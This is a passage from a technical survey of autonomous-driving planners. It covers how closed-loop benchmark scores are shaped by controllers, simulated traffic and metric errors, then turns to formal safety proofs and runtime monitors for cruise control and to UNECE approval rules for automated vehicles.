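One way to tell a bad plan from bad tracking is to send a good plan through the same controller. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found that their learned planner sometimes scraped obstacles while passing them, often because it returned to its lane too early. PDM-Lite, which the planner was trained to imitate, used the same controller without this problem, so they attributed the scrapes to the planned path. PDM-Lite leaves so little room around obstacles that a small error in copying its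 path can cause a collision. The comparison shows that the controller can follow a good path, although it may follow a rougher one less accurately.

### A learned brake that holds the car still

A learned control head can also raise or lower a planner's score. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving*, Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first ran Bench2Drive with a PID controller alone, then added a network that outputs throttle, steering and brake. The car's throttle and steering are each the average of the PID controller's and the network's values, and the network can brake even when the PID controller does not.

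| Controller | Reverses when stuck | Releases a held brake | Routes scored | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | no | 218 | 59.01 |
| PID | yes | no | 217 | 60.56 |
| PID and learned head | yes | no | 218 | 65.51 |
| PID and learned head | yes | yes | 216 | 67.10 |

The learned head added 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.4, on the 217 routes common to the second and third configurations. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.66 to 0.42 per route. Part of the gain may come from extra training that the PID version did not receive.

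The learned head also caused deadlocks. On 26 of the 42 routes where the car got stuck, the head was holding the brake while the planned trajectory had the car moving, mostly at 2 to 3.5 m/s. The reversing rule could not help because it acts only when the car is applying throttle without moving. The planner lost points for these stops even though it had not planned them.

Que and colleagues then added a rule that gives the PID controller control of the throttle and brake after the car has stood still for 20 seconds, until it reaches 2 m/s or 3 seconds pass. On the common routes, blocked routes fell from 41 to 24, but vehicle collisions rose from 0.44 to 0.62 per route. The score rose by 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is no clear improvement. The car finished thirteen previously blocked routes without the rule ever acting, so much of the change may be ordinary variation between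 runs.

If scores vary as much across Dev10's ten routes as they did in the comparison with the learned head, the standard error is about 11 points. UniAD's 34-point loss is then too large to dismiss as chance, but its 5-point lead over the constant-speed baseline could easily be chance.

### What IDM traffic cannot do

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the IDM cars follow the centreline of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because the developers considered their behaviour too hard to model, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IDM cars do not detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, so they ignore a merging car until it is in front of them, then brake too hard. A planner can exploit this by forcing its way in, since the car behind will always brake. But it gets no practice at the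 negotiation that happens in real traffic, where one driver edges over and another makes room.

IDM traffic can also cause collisions that a real driver would avoid. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) describes a junction where an IDM car takes the right of way as if the ego vehicle were not there. In the paper's eight-second simulations with Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle, IDM cars rarely hit each other, but 2.3% of them hit the ego vehicle, compared with 1.5% when the other cars replayed their recordings.

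### What happens when learned cars replace IDM cars

nuPlan-R replaces the IDM with a diffusion model trained to generate realistic traffic. To save computation, it controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, judged by their distance, relative speed and heading. The rest replay their recordings.

On Test14-random, a set of ordinary nuPlan scenarios, replacing IDM cars with the learned traffic lowered the plain IDM planner's score from 72.4 to 70.8 and PDM-Closed's from 91.6 to 90.6. Diffusion Planner's score rose from 83.2 to 88.5, and the recorded human drive's rose from 75.9 to 94.3. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners do better in realistic traffic, but the score of one of their five, RasterModel, fell from 68.6 to 66.3.

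The results were very different with SMART, another learned traffic model. Hagedorn and colleagues trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios and used it to drive the simulated vehicles, with a new decision every half second. Nearly all of the 14 planners they tested scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used SMART, and its results make it possible to compare four kinds of traffic on Test14-hard. The nuPlan-R column comes from Peng and colleagues.

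| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM | nuPlan-R | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66.0 | 76.1 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 69.2 | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 69.7 | 61.6 | 73.4 | 57.5 |

Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed by 8 points in nuPlan-R but loses to it by 11 points when SMART simulates the traffic. Both tests use traffic models learned from data, so testing in "realistic traffic" does not settle which planner is better.

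The nuPlan-R scores are close to those in replayed traffic, differing by less than 4 points for all four planners here and by less than 1 point for the same four on Test14-random. One explanation is that the learned cars rarely depart far from their recordings, and many other cars do not depart from them at all. This would also explain the human drive's score of 94.3, since a recorded drive does well when the surrounding traffic behaves as it did during the recording. That score suggests that the traffic does not create false faults, but it is little evidence of how the cars react when a planner does something the human did not.

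Learned traffic may also favour planners trained on similar data, because it creates situations like the ones they were trained on. This cannot fully explain the nuPlan-R results, since SMART was also trained on nuPlan recordings and the imitation planners did worse in SMART traffic.

The effect on lane changes is larger still. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, scored 84.1 with IDM traffic and 63.4 with SMART traffic on interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios. Its lead over PDM-Closed shrank from 23 points to 9. Much of its apparent skill at changing lanes therefore depended on how IDM cars respond.

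A planner's way of predicting other cars can also suit IDM traffic in particular. Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM-Closed's assumption of constant speed and direction predicted motion a tenth of a second ahead better than a learned predictor in every kind of traffic they tested, with a larger advantage against IDM cars than against SMART cars. They used this assumption to filter their own planner's proposals in IDM traffic, which raised its Test14-hard score from 79.6 to 83.0, and left the filter out when they tested with SMART.

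Planners can also take a shortcut by memorising CARLA's scripted hazards. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner braked for a parked car before it pulled out, because that arrangement of parked cars appeared only in that scenario. When they placed the ego vehicle less than 6 metres from the car, the planner instead planned to continue at 36 km/h and would have hit it. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. Moving objects in a familiar scene shows whether a planner is responding to the hazard or only repeating a memorised response.

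### When the planner and the examiner use the same formula

PDM-Closed, the planner by Dauner and colleagues, picks its trajectories with nearly the same formula that nuPlan uses to grade them, although this probably explains only a small part of its success on Val14.

Learned planners can also be tuned to a metric. For the NAVSIM benchmark, Que and colleagues trained a network to predict the benchmark's component scores for 8,192 stored trajectories, and the car then followed the trajectory with the best combined prediction. This raised their score only from 85.2 to 85.4. Using the network to score the planner's own trajectories as well raised it to 85.9.

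A simple check is to grade the same drives differently. Peng and colleagues count the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which excludes major failures, and the share in which every core component scores above half the maximum. On Test14-hard in nuPlan-R, PDM-Closed and PlanTF avoided major failures about equally often, in 81% and 79% of scenarios. But PDM-Closed scored above half on every core component in only 47% of scenarios, compared with 67% for PlanTF. These measures reuse nuPlan's components, so they can reveal an unbalanced planner but not a fault in the components themselves.

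Bench2Drive's comfort score compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates look 57 times too high, and it doubles the measured jerk because it assumes the wrong sampling rate. It scores each second of the drive separately, so every second a car stands still counts as comfortable. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and time spent standing still.

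They fixed the calculations and divided each route into 100 segments of equal length, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. VAD, which stood still 48% of the time, fell from 46.0 to 37.2, while SparseDriveV2, which stood still 7% of the time, rose from 7.8 to 50.3. Under the old scores, good driving on this benchmark appeared to require a rough ride. With the corrected scores, that relationship disappears when models are compared at the same driving speed.

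### A procedure for attributing a score

A team can find most of these problems without retraining its planner. It should first run the unchanged system several times to learn how much the score varies, then make one change at a time on the same routes.

1. **Log every override.** At each step, record the steering, throttle and brake that the planner's output implies, the values the simulator receives and the rule responsible for any difference. Recovery rules and learned brakes belong in this log too. If another component often replaces the planner's choice, repeat the test with that component switched off.
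2. **Run a trivial baseline.** In CARLA this can be a car that follows the route at constant speed, and in nuPlan the plain IDM. If the planner's lead over it is within the normal variation, the team needs more routes or harder ones before it can claim that the planner adds anything.
3. **Swap the controller.** Keep the planner's weights fixed and send a reference plan, such as PDM-Lite's, through both controllers. If both plans do badly with one controller, suspect the controller. If only the learned plan does badly, look at its waypoints. For a planner that simulates the test's controller internally, change the real controller but leave the planner's copy alone, to see how much it relies on an exact match.
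4. **Swap the traffic.** Use replayed cars, IDM cars and at least one learned model, and publish all the scores. If two planners change places, as PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner do on Test14-hard, report which traffic favours which planner instead of naming a winner.

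## Proving properties of the controllers

A closed-loop test covers only the situations that someone ran. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 440 million km of test driving to show with 95% confidence that it drives better than people do. Each major software change would require the same distance again. A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions.

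For car following, such a proof typically shows that the gap never reaches zero, provided that the car starts far enough behind its leader, the leader never brakes harder than $B$, the car can always brake at $b$ or harder, and the controller decides at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Here $b$ accounts for friction and $\varepsilon$ for delay. If the road is too slippery for the car to reach $b$, the guarantee no longer applies.

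### Keeping room to stop

Let $x_f$ be the position of the follower's front bumper and $x_l$ that of the leader's rear bumper. If both cars brake now, at $b$ and $B$, they come to rest at

$$F = x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b}, \qquad L = x_l + \frac{v_l^2}{2B}$$

The follower is initially safe if $F < L$. While it brakes at $b$ or harder, $F$ cannot move forwards, because its rate of change, $v_f(1 + a_f/b)$, is zero or negative. $L$ cannot move backwards, because the leader never brakes harder than $B$. The follower therefore stops short of the leader.

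The cars must also not touch before they stop. They can't if $B \ge b$, since at the moment of contact $F < L$ would mean the follower was slower and the gap was growing. If the follower has stronger brakes, comparing stopping points is not enough. Suppose a car at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and its leader, at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s². A gap of 7 metres puts the stopping points in the right order, but the cars collide after 0.8 seconds, and they need a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid this.

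The condition has to hold at every decision. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, with $b$ = 4 m/s² and $B$ = 8 m/s², the required gap is 50 − 25 = 25 metres, so the follower is safe if it brakes at once. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second while the leader brakes fully, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the required gap rises to 51.5 metres. Even if the follower then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stopped leader at 14.6 m/s.

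The controller may therefore accelerate only if $F < L$ will still hold at its next decision, whatever the leader does in between. If the condition holds at the start and every permitted choice preserves it, it is an invariant, meaning that it holds throughout a drive of any length.

### Cruise control for any number of cars

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, built their proof on this invariant. Their model is a short program that alternates between decisions and motion. The leader picks any acceleration between $-B$ and $A$, the maximum acceleration. The follower has three options:

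- It may always brake at a rate between $b$ and $B$.
- If it has stopped, it may stay where it is.
- It may choose any acceleration up to $A$ if

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v_f\right) < x_l + \frac{v_l^2}{2B}$$

The cars then move for up to $\varepsilon$ seconds and the program repeats. Rearranging the inequality gives exactly the RSS distance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published six years later, with $\varepsilon$ as the response time. With the values above, $A$ = 2 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ = 1 second, the distance is again 56.5 metres.

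Loos and colleagues checked the two-car proof with KeYmaera, a program that verifies proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They then extended the result to a lane with any number of cars. Each car needs to watch only the car directly ahead, and reaction delays do not add up along the line, because every car keeps enough room to stop whatever happens ahead.

Lane changes are harder because two cars may merge at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, and the third may receive requests to slow down and speed up at the same time. The model avoids this by letting a car enter a lane only if it would be a safe distance from both its new leader and its new follower. During the change, the car counts as being in both lanes. The theorem then covers any number of cars on any number of lanes. The proof is modular, so a team that changes the cruise controller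 only has to redo the two-car part.

The theorem applies only when every car on the road obeys the rule. Among human drivers, only the two-car result still holds, so the car will not run into a leader if it starts safely behind it. The model also assumes that lanes are straight and that each acceleration takes effect as soon as the controller sets it.

### Building the controller from its specification

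Engineers can also start from the requirements and have a program compute a controller that meets them. *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, 2016) translates the ISO standard for cruise control into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The time gap must always be at least 1 second, and braking must never exceed 0.3 times gravity. The car must eventually settle at 25 m/s or, behind a slower car, at a time gap of 1.4 seconds.

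The translation exposed an ambiguity in "maintain the desired speed". If the phrase means only "do not exceed it", a car that never moves meets the specification. Nilsson and colleagues therefore also computed controllers for a stricter version, in which the speed must stay within 1 m/s of the target.

To find a controller, the program starts with every combination of car speed, gap and leader speed that satisfies the safety rule. It removes each combination from which the leader could force a violation within half a second, whatever the car did. It repeats this step on the remaining combinations until it finds no more to remove. From any combination that is left, the car always has at least one safe command, and the controller chooses from the safe commands.

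Nilsson and colleagues did this in two ways. The first described the set with flat-sided shapes and took 1 minute and 50 seconds to compute. The second divided the possible states into a fine grid and took about 88 hours, but it handles nonlinear equations directly and always finishes. Both controllers kept within their limits in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, when another car cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed down.

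The guarantee assumes that the leader never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s takes 206 metres to stop, compared with 25 metres in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². When Nilsson and colleagues allowed leader braking of 3 m/s² and a higher top speed, the set of safe states shrank. No controller can keep the car safe after every cut-in, so the proof covers only cut-ins that leave the car inside the set. Because the program computes the set explicitly, engineers know exactly when to hand over to emergency braking.

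Later work treats whether a safe command exists as a separate question from how to design a controller. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (August 2026) develops proof rules for showing that some safe command always exists, and uses cruise control as an example.

### Checking every plan while driving

Both of these methods fix the traffic situation in advance. In town, a car meets crossings, pedestrians and parked vans in combinations that nobody can list. Pek and Althoff (2020), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, have the car check each plan as it drives:

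1. For every detected road user, the program computes all the places that person or vehicle could legally reach at each moment. This is reachability analysis.
2. It finds the last moment at which the car could follow the planner's trajectory and still escape to safety.
3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all those places and ends in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
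4. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new plan. If not, it continues with the previous plan, including the fail-safe part it has stored.

The proof is again by induction, starting from a parked car, which is safe. If the car is now following a verified plan, at the next step it either has a new verified plan or continues with the old one, which already allowed for every legal movement by other road users. The car therefore causes no collision as long as other road users follow the rules the program assumes. Pek and colleagues list these rules, which include limits on acceleration and no lane changes into oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks a rule, the program no longer assumes from then on that they will follow it.

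Pek and Althoff tried this in a BMW 7-series with a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. When the planner drove the BMW at about 10 m/s towards a foam car, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the BMW just short of it. The 127 driving experiments also included simulated cut-ins, in which the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

To measure how often the method would intervene, Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips on a 17 km route near Munich and ran the method on the recordings. On the trip with the most interventions, it verified 98.36% of 6,157 situations. They examined the other 101 by hand.

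| Reason for intervening | Cases | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | yes |
| uncertain perception | 18 | yes |
| pedestrian entering the road | 3 | yes |
| right-of-way rules missing from the program | 33 | no |
| solver failed to find an existing solution | 14 | no |
| vehicle ahead drove off the map | 7 | no |

The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Prediction and fail-safe planning together took about 36 milliseconds, fast enough for a planner that runs 20 times a second.

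### From a verified monitor to an unverified planner

As the random planner shows, these proofs matter for learned systems because the induction doesn't depend on where the plan came from. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) makes this explicit by letting the ordinary controller output any acceleration, so the proof holds for every possible controller, including a neural network.

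Three facts are enough to prove that the car stays safe. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. Any action that passes the monitor keeps the invariant true until the next check. The fallback also keeps the invariant true from any state that satisfies it. At each step the car takes either an action that passed the monitor or the fallback, and both are safe. Developers can therefore retrain the planner without changing the proof.

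The Simplex design from the section on overriding requests relies on this reasoning, but the systems described there mostly lack the third fact. For example, the fallback that took over from TransFuser++ planned turns that its tracking controller could not follow.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how to derive the monitor from the proof. In its introductory example, a car's position $p$ must stay above zero, and the controller sets the velocity $v$ at least once every $T$ seconds. The monitor is the inequality $p + Tv > 0$. At 10 metres with $T$ = 0.5 seconds, it allows any velocity above −20 m/s. The formula for car following is longer, but the software evaluates it the same way.

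They describe three uses for such a formula. A monitor can check each action against it and substitute the fallback when the action fails. If the network rates several actions, a shield can take the highest-rated one that passes. For example, if the network's first choice is to speed up and that fails, but its second choice is to hold its speed and that passes, the car can hold its speed instead of braking. Finally, a program can search offline for any state in which the network would choose a failing action. If no such state exists, the car needs no monitor.

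Prebet and colleagues applied this to networks trained in highway-env to drive in a single lane with other cars ahead or behind. Their proof allows the reaction time and braking power to vary within bounds during the drive. The offline search found many unsafe actions in the networks. It also showed that highway-env did not match the written specification for the task, so a network could learn behaviour acceptable in the simulator but unsafe under the specification.

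*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, from November 2026, verifies a learned controller and corrects it when verification fails. All of its cruise control runs ended with a controller certified safe for an unlimited time, but the certification only covers following a vehicle that holds a constant speed.

### Proofs for the IDM and for steering

The proofs closest to the IDM come from Albeaik and colleagues, who repaired the formula so that it always has a solution. They wrote the proofs by hand and assumed no limit on braking. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves a related result for the simpler linear rule that Gunter and colleagues fitted to commercial cruise control. In a line of cars that follow this rule, again with no braking limit, each gap stays above a fixed distance plus a multiple of the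 car's speed, whatever the first car does.

A team can, however, use the IDM without a proof of the formula itself by treating it as another unverified planner and putting the monitor from Loos and colleagues beneath it. With the ACC values, the IDM settles 34 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s. If the car checks ten times a second and can brake at 6 m/s², and the leader can brake at 8 m/s², the monitor requires a gap of 10.8 metres, so it would never intervene in steady following. Under the assumptions behind the 56.5-metre distance, it would constantly override the IDM.

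Steering is harder to verify because the equations contain sines and tangents. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied Autoware's pure-pursuit steering and PID speed control. Ishii replaced them with a looser model, in which the car may follow any curve that passes close enough to the next waypoint. If the waypoint is at $(x, y)$ relative to the car, the curvature $k$ must satisfy

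$$\left|\frac{k(x^2 + y^2 - \epsilon^2)}{2} - y\right| < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted position error. For a waypoint 10 metres straight ahead and an error of 0.4 metres, this admits any curve with a radius above about 125 metres. The proof, checked in KeYmaera X, shows that the car stays near its planned path and that it can reach the waypoint.

Ishii recorded Autoware in two simulators to test whether its commands met the model's conditions. The software came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions and about 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. An error of 0.4 metres is about half the space an ordinary car has on either side in its lane. The recordings support the match between software and model only for Ishii's drives, on one map of Tokyo.

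Separate proofs for steering and cruise control do not automatically hold when the two controllers run together, because the car's speed affects how it turns. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) addresses the two together.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Engineers can allow for small measurement errors by adding a margin to the required gap. If the software overestimates the speed of a leader at 20 m/s by 1 m/s, with $B$ = 8 m/s², it underestimates the gap by 2.6 metres. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, included sensor noise and uncertain starting positions in their calculation and tested the method on a real car. Missed vehicles are still a problem, because Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon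 as it enters the field of view, and a learned detector does not guarantee this.

Choosing the wrong leader has the same effect as missing the right one. Loos and colleagues assume that each car can identify its leader at every update, and they suggest that cars broadcast their position and lane. Pek and Althoff's method is less vulnerable to this error because it checks the plan against every detected road user. It still relies on the map to predict where each may go, which led to the seven interventions for a vehicle that left the map.

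Tyre grip is a more serious gap. The proofs hold for any value of $b$, but the software has to use one that the road can supply. If it assumes braking at 4 m/s² and a wet road allows only 3, a car at 20 m/s needs almost 17 metres more to stop than it has allowed for. Pek and Althoff's planner accounts for simultaneous braking and turning. With 8 m/s² of grip in total, a car braking at 4 has 6.9 left for turning, and the planner limits the curvature accordingly. But the total is a fixed setting, and none of these methods measures the road's grip.

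Researchers have made more progress on the problem of code that differs from the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* turns a verified RSS model into Python through steps that each preserve the proof, so the proof also applies to the Python code. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* proves that a practical design stays within a verified abstract one before building it in Simulink, a common engineering tool. A fault can also be harmless if the design allows for it. When Pek and Althoff's solver failed, the car would have followed its stored plan unnecessarily but safely. Pek and colleagues keep that plan in redundant memory so that it survives a computer failure.

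Excessive caution comes partly from how the model is written. In the model by Loos and colleagues, a car 50 metres behind its leader, with both at 20 m/s, must brake at 4 m/s² because the gap is less than the 56.5 metres it needs to choose its acceleration freely. Holding its speed for another second would require only 45 metres, so a finer rule could allow it to do so. Checking more often, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 seconds instead of 1, also reduces the gap needed for free choice from 56.5 to 28 metres. That gap cannot fall below 25 metres unless the leader is assumed to have weaker brakes.

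Proving that a car never collides does not prove that it makes progress, since a parked car also meets that condition. Progress needs a separate proof, such as Ishii's theorem about reaching waypoints, and in traffic progress depends on other drivers leaving room. In the highway-env tests by Tsai and Hariri, one collision-avoidance method intervened about 50 times per run, and the car completed its mission in 40% of runs, compared with 44% when nothing supervised the planner.

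## Meeting approval rules, and what companies have built

A company needs more than a proof or a high benchmark score to sell an automated car. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority must first approve the vehicle type, mostly under rules that countries negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The UN rules mainly concern what the whole car does on the road, so they apply in the same way whether a neural network or a formula chose the manoeuvre. The choice between them mostly affects what evidence the company can show.

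### Following distance

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed for long periods on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be ready to take over when the car demands it. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. It is now 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

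Up to 60 km/h, the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h therefore needs a gap of at least 26.7 metres. Above that speed, national traffic rules apply.

With the ACC values from the tuning section, the IDM settles 27.9 metres behind its leader at 60 km/h, which narrowly meets the rule. It would fail if the time headway $T$ were below about 1.43 seconds. Kesting and colleagues' strategy of halving $T$ when leaving a jam would also break the rule, because at 40 km/h it gives a gap of about 10 metres and the regulation requires 15.6.

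The car must also avoid hitting a leader that brakes at full force, unless that leader has just cut in too closely. The minimum gap alone does not ensure this. Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 km/h and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². A follower that responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 14 metres, but one that responds after one second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 34 metres.

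When something disturbs the gap, the car must restore it without braking harshly and must have some strategy against "significant string instability". The rule sets no numerical limit for instability. The rule would be hard to apply to the commercial cruise controls in the earlier road tests, which amplified disturbances but are a different class of product.

Any braking request above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The plain IDM can request harder braking than this in ordinary traffic, as in the earlier example of a slower leader 60 metres ahead. A team that wants approval for an IDM-based system therefore needs to detect slower vehicles earlier or use a version of the formula that brakes more gently.

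### One cut-in, three answers

The rule for cut-ins uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane line,

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

with speeds in m/s and times in seconds. Multiplying both sides by $v_{\text{rel}}$ shows where the numbers come from. The gap must exceed $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$, the distance needed to lose the closing speed at 6 m/s², plus the distance the cars close in 0.35 seconds. The rule assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

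Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 64 km/h moves in from the next lane, so the closing speed is 10 m/s. The rule requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. With a gap of 12 metres, a car that responds exactly as the formula assumes avoids the collision by 17 centimetres.

In situations the rule does not cover, the car must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation offers two models of such a driver as guidance. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that these models separate accidents the system should prevent from those it need not.

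The first model's driver notices a cut-in once the other car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which then builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The second model's driver anticipates the cut-in from the other car's sideways motion and reacts after 0.75 seconds, braking at between 4 and 6 m/s² once the danger is clear.

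To compare them on the same 12-metre cut-in, we assume the other car is 1.9 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s. The times in the table start when its tyre is 0.3 metres past the line.

| | Braking begins | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut-in rule | 0.35 s after | 6 m/s² at once | no contact, 0.17 m left |
| first driver model | 0.43 s after | builds up to 7.6 m/s² | collision at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
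| second driver model | 0.35 s before | builds up to at least 4 m/s² | no contact, more than 1 m left |

The first driver crashes despite having the strongest brakes, while the second avoids the crash by braking gently and early. The accident is therefore preventable only under the second model. The explicit rule settles this case by requiring the car to avoid the collision. In cases the rule doesn't cover, a company's choice of model can determine whether a crash counts against its system.

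The plain IDM would output more than enough braking here, so the result depends on the brakes, the delay and when the software starts treating the other car as the leader. If the software waits until that car's centre crosses the line, braking starts another 0.65 seconds later. With the same 0.35-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, the cars then collide at a closing speed of 8.7 m/s. Meeting this rule depends more on predicting the cut-in, which a learned component usually does, than on the acceleration formula.

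### Conditions for changing lanes

A car may start a routine lane change only for a reason, such as overtaking, and only if it has sensors facing forwards, sideways and backwards. It should not make a faster car in the new lane brake at all. If it has to, that car must not need more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second of travel behind. The 0.4 seconds becomes 1.4 if the approaching car was not fully visible to the sensors for a second beforehand. In symbols, with the automated car at speed $v$ and the other closing at $\Delta v$, the gap must be at least

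$$d = 0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2 \times 3} + v$$

For a car at 25 m/s with another approaching from behind at 30 m/s, the regulation requires 31 metres. The MOBIL rule from the section on lane changes required 49 metres, so it was stricter than the law. It was too lax in the other cases. When both cars were travelling at 25 m/s, MOBIL accepted a gap of 17 metres, but the regulation requires one second of travel, or 25 metres. When the follower was travelling at 20 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s, MOBIL accepted a gap of less than 1 metre, but the regulation requires 20 metres. A team that uses MOBIL, or a learned planner in its place, can add the legal distance as a separate check.

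If the sensors detect no car behind, the software must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the assumed speed is 160 km/h. For a car travelling at 90 km/h, the sensors must then cover about 96 metres behind it before it may pull out.

The car should also keep its sideways acceleration below 1 m/s², not counting what the bend requires. On the smooth path from the earlier section, moving 3.5 metres sideways within this limit takes at least 4.5 seconds. In June 2025, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted an amendment that also limits routine lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks UNECE's working papers.

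### What the approver examines

The company has to document how the system works and why it is safe. The approving authority checks the safety argument, then uses spot checks and tests to confirm that the company built what it described. Some of the most sensitive analysis stays at the company's offices, where inspectors can read it.

The documents must list every input, explain how it affects the system's behaviour, and state every output with the range over which the system controls it. This is easy for a cruise controller with three inputs and an acceleration limit. For a planner that reads millions of camera pixels, a list of inputs is little help in predicting how the car will respond. With a fixed limit below the planner, the company can state at least one thing about the output exactly. Companies must also describe the data processing if the system continues to learn.

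Approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

### The regulation for fully automated driving

Regulation No. 157 covers a motorway function with a driver ready to take over. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a much broader text on automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

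As of December 2026, the new regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It will take effect on the day of adoption, which will be the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a separate agreement that includes the US, but it does not automatically become US law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of such a text, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

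Both texts require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. Neither text sets a single score to reach. The company must still test in simulation, on a track and on public roads, according to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

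For a car with a learned planner and a classical safety filter, one branch of the argument might claim that the car never hits a leader that brakes fully. The company could support this with a proof about the filter, measurements of the brakes and their delay, and tests of how reliably the sensors detect the leader. The proof and the brake measurements can be strong evidence, but the sensor tests are statistical and limit the strength of the whole branch. Claims about the planner itself, such as that it yields correctly at junctions, rest almost entirely on tests and records from the road.

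The safety level is again that of a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which companies would explain how they apply this standard, either by using a reference driver or by describing the required behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The two cut-in models disagree, which suggests why an approver would want that explanation.

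End-to-end systems have no special rules yet. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the working group identify the problems they raise and then decide whether to amend the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan noted that it is hard to see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage data, training and model changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The group is due to deliver its proposals by January 2029.

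### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

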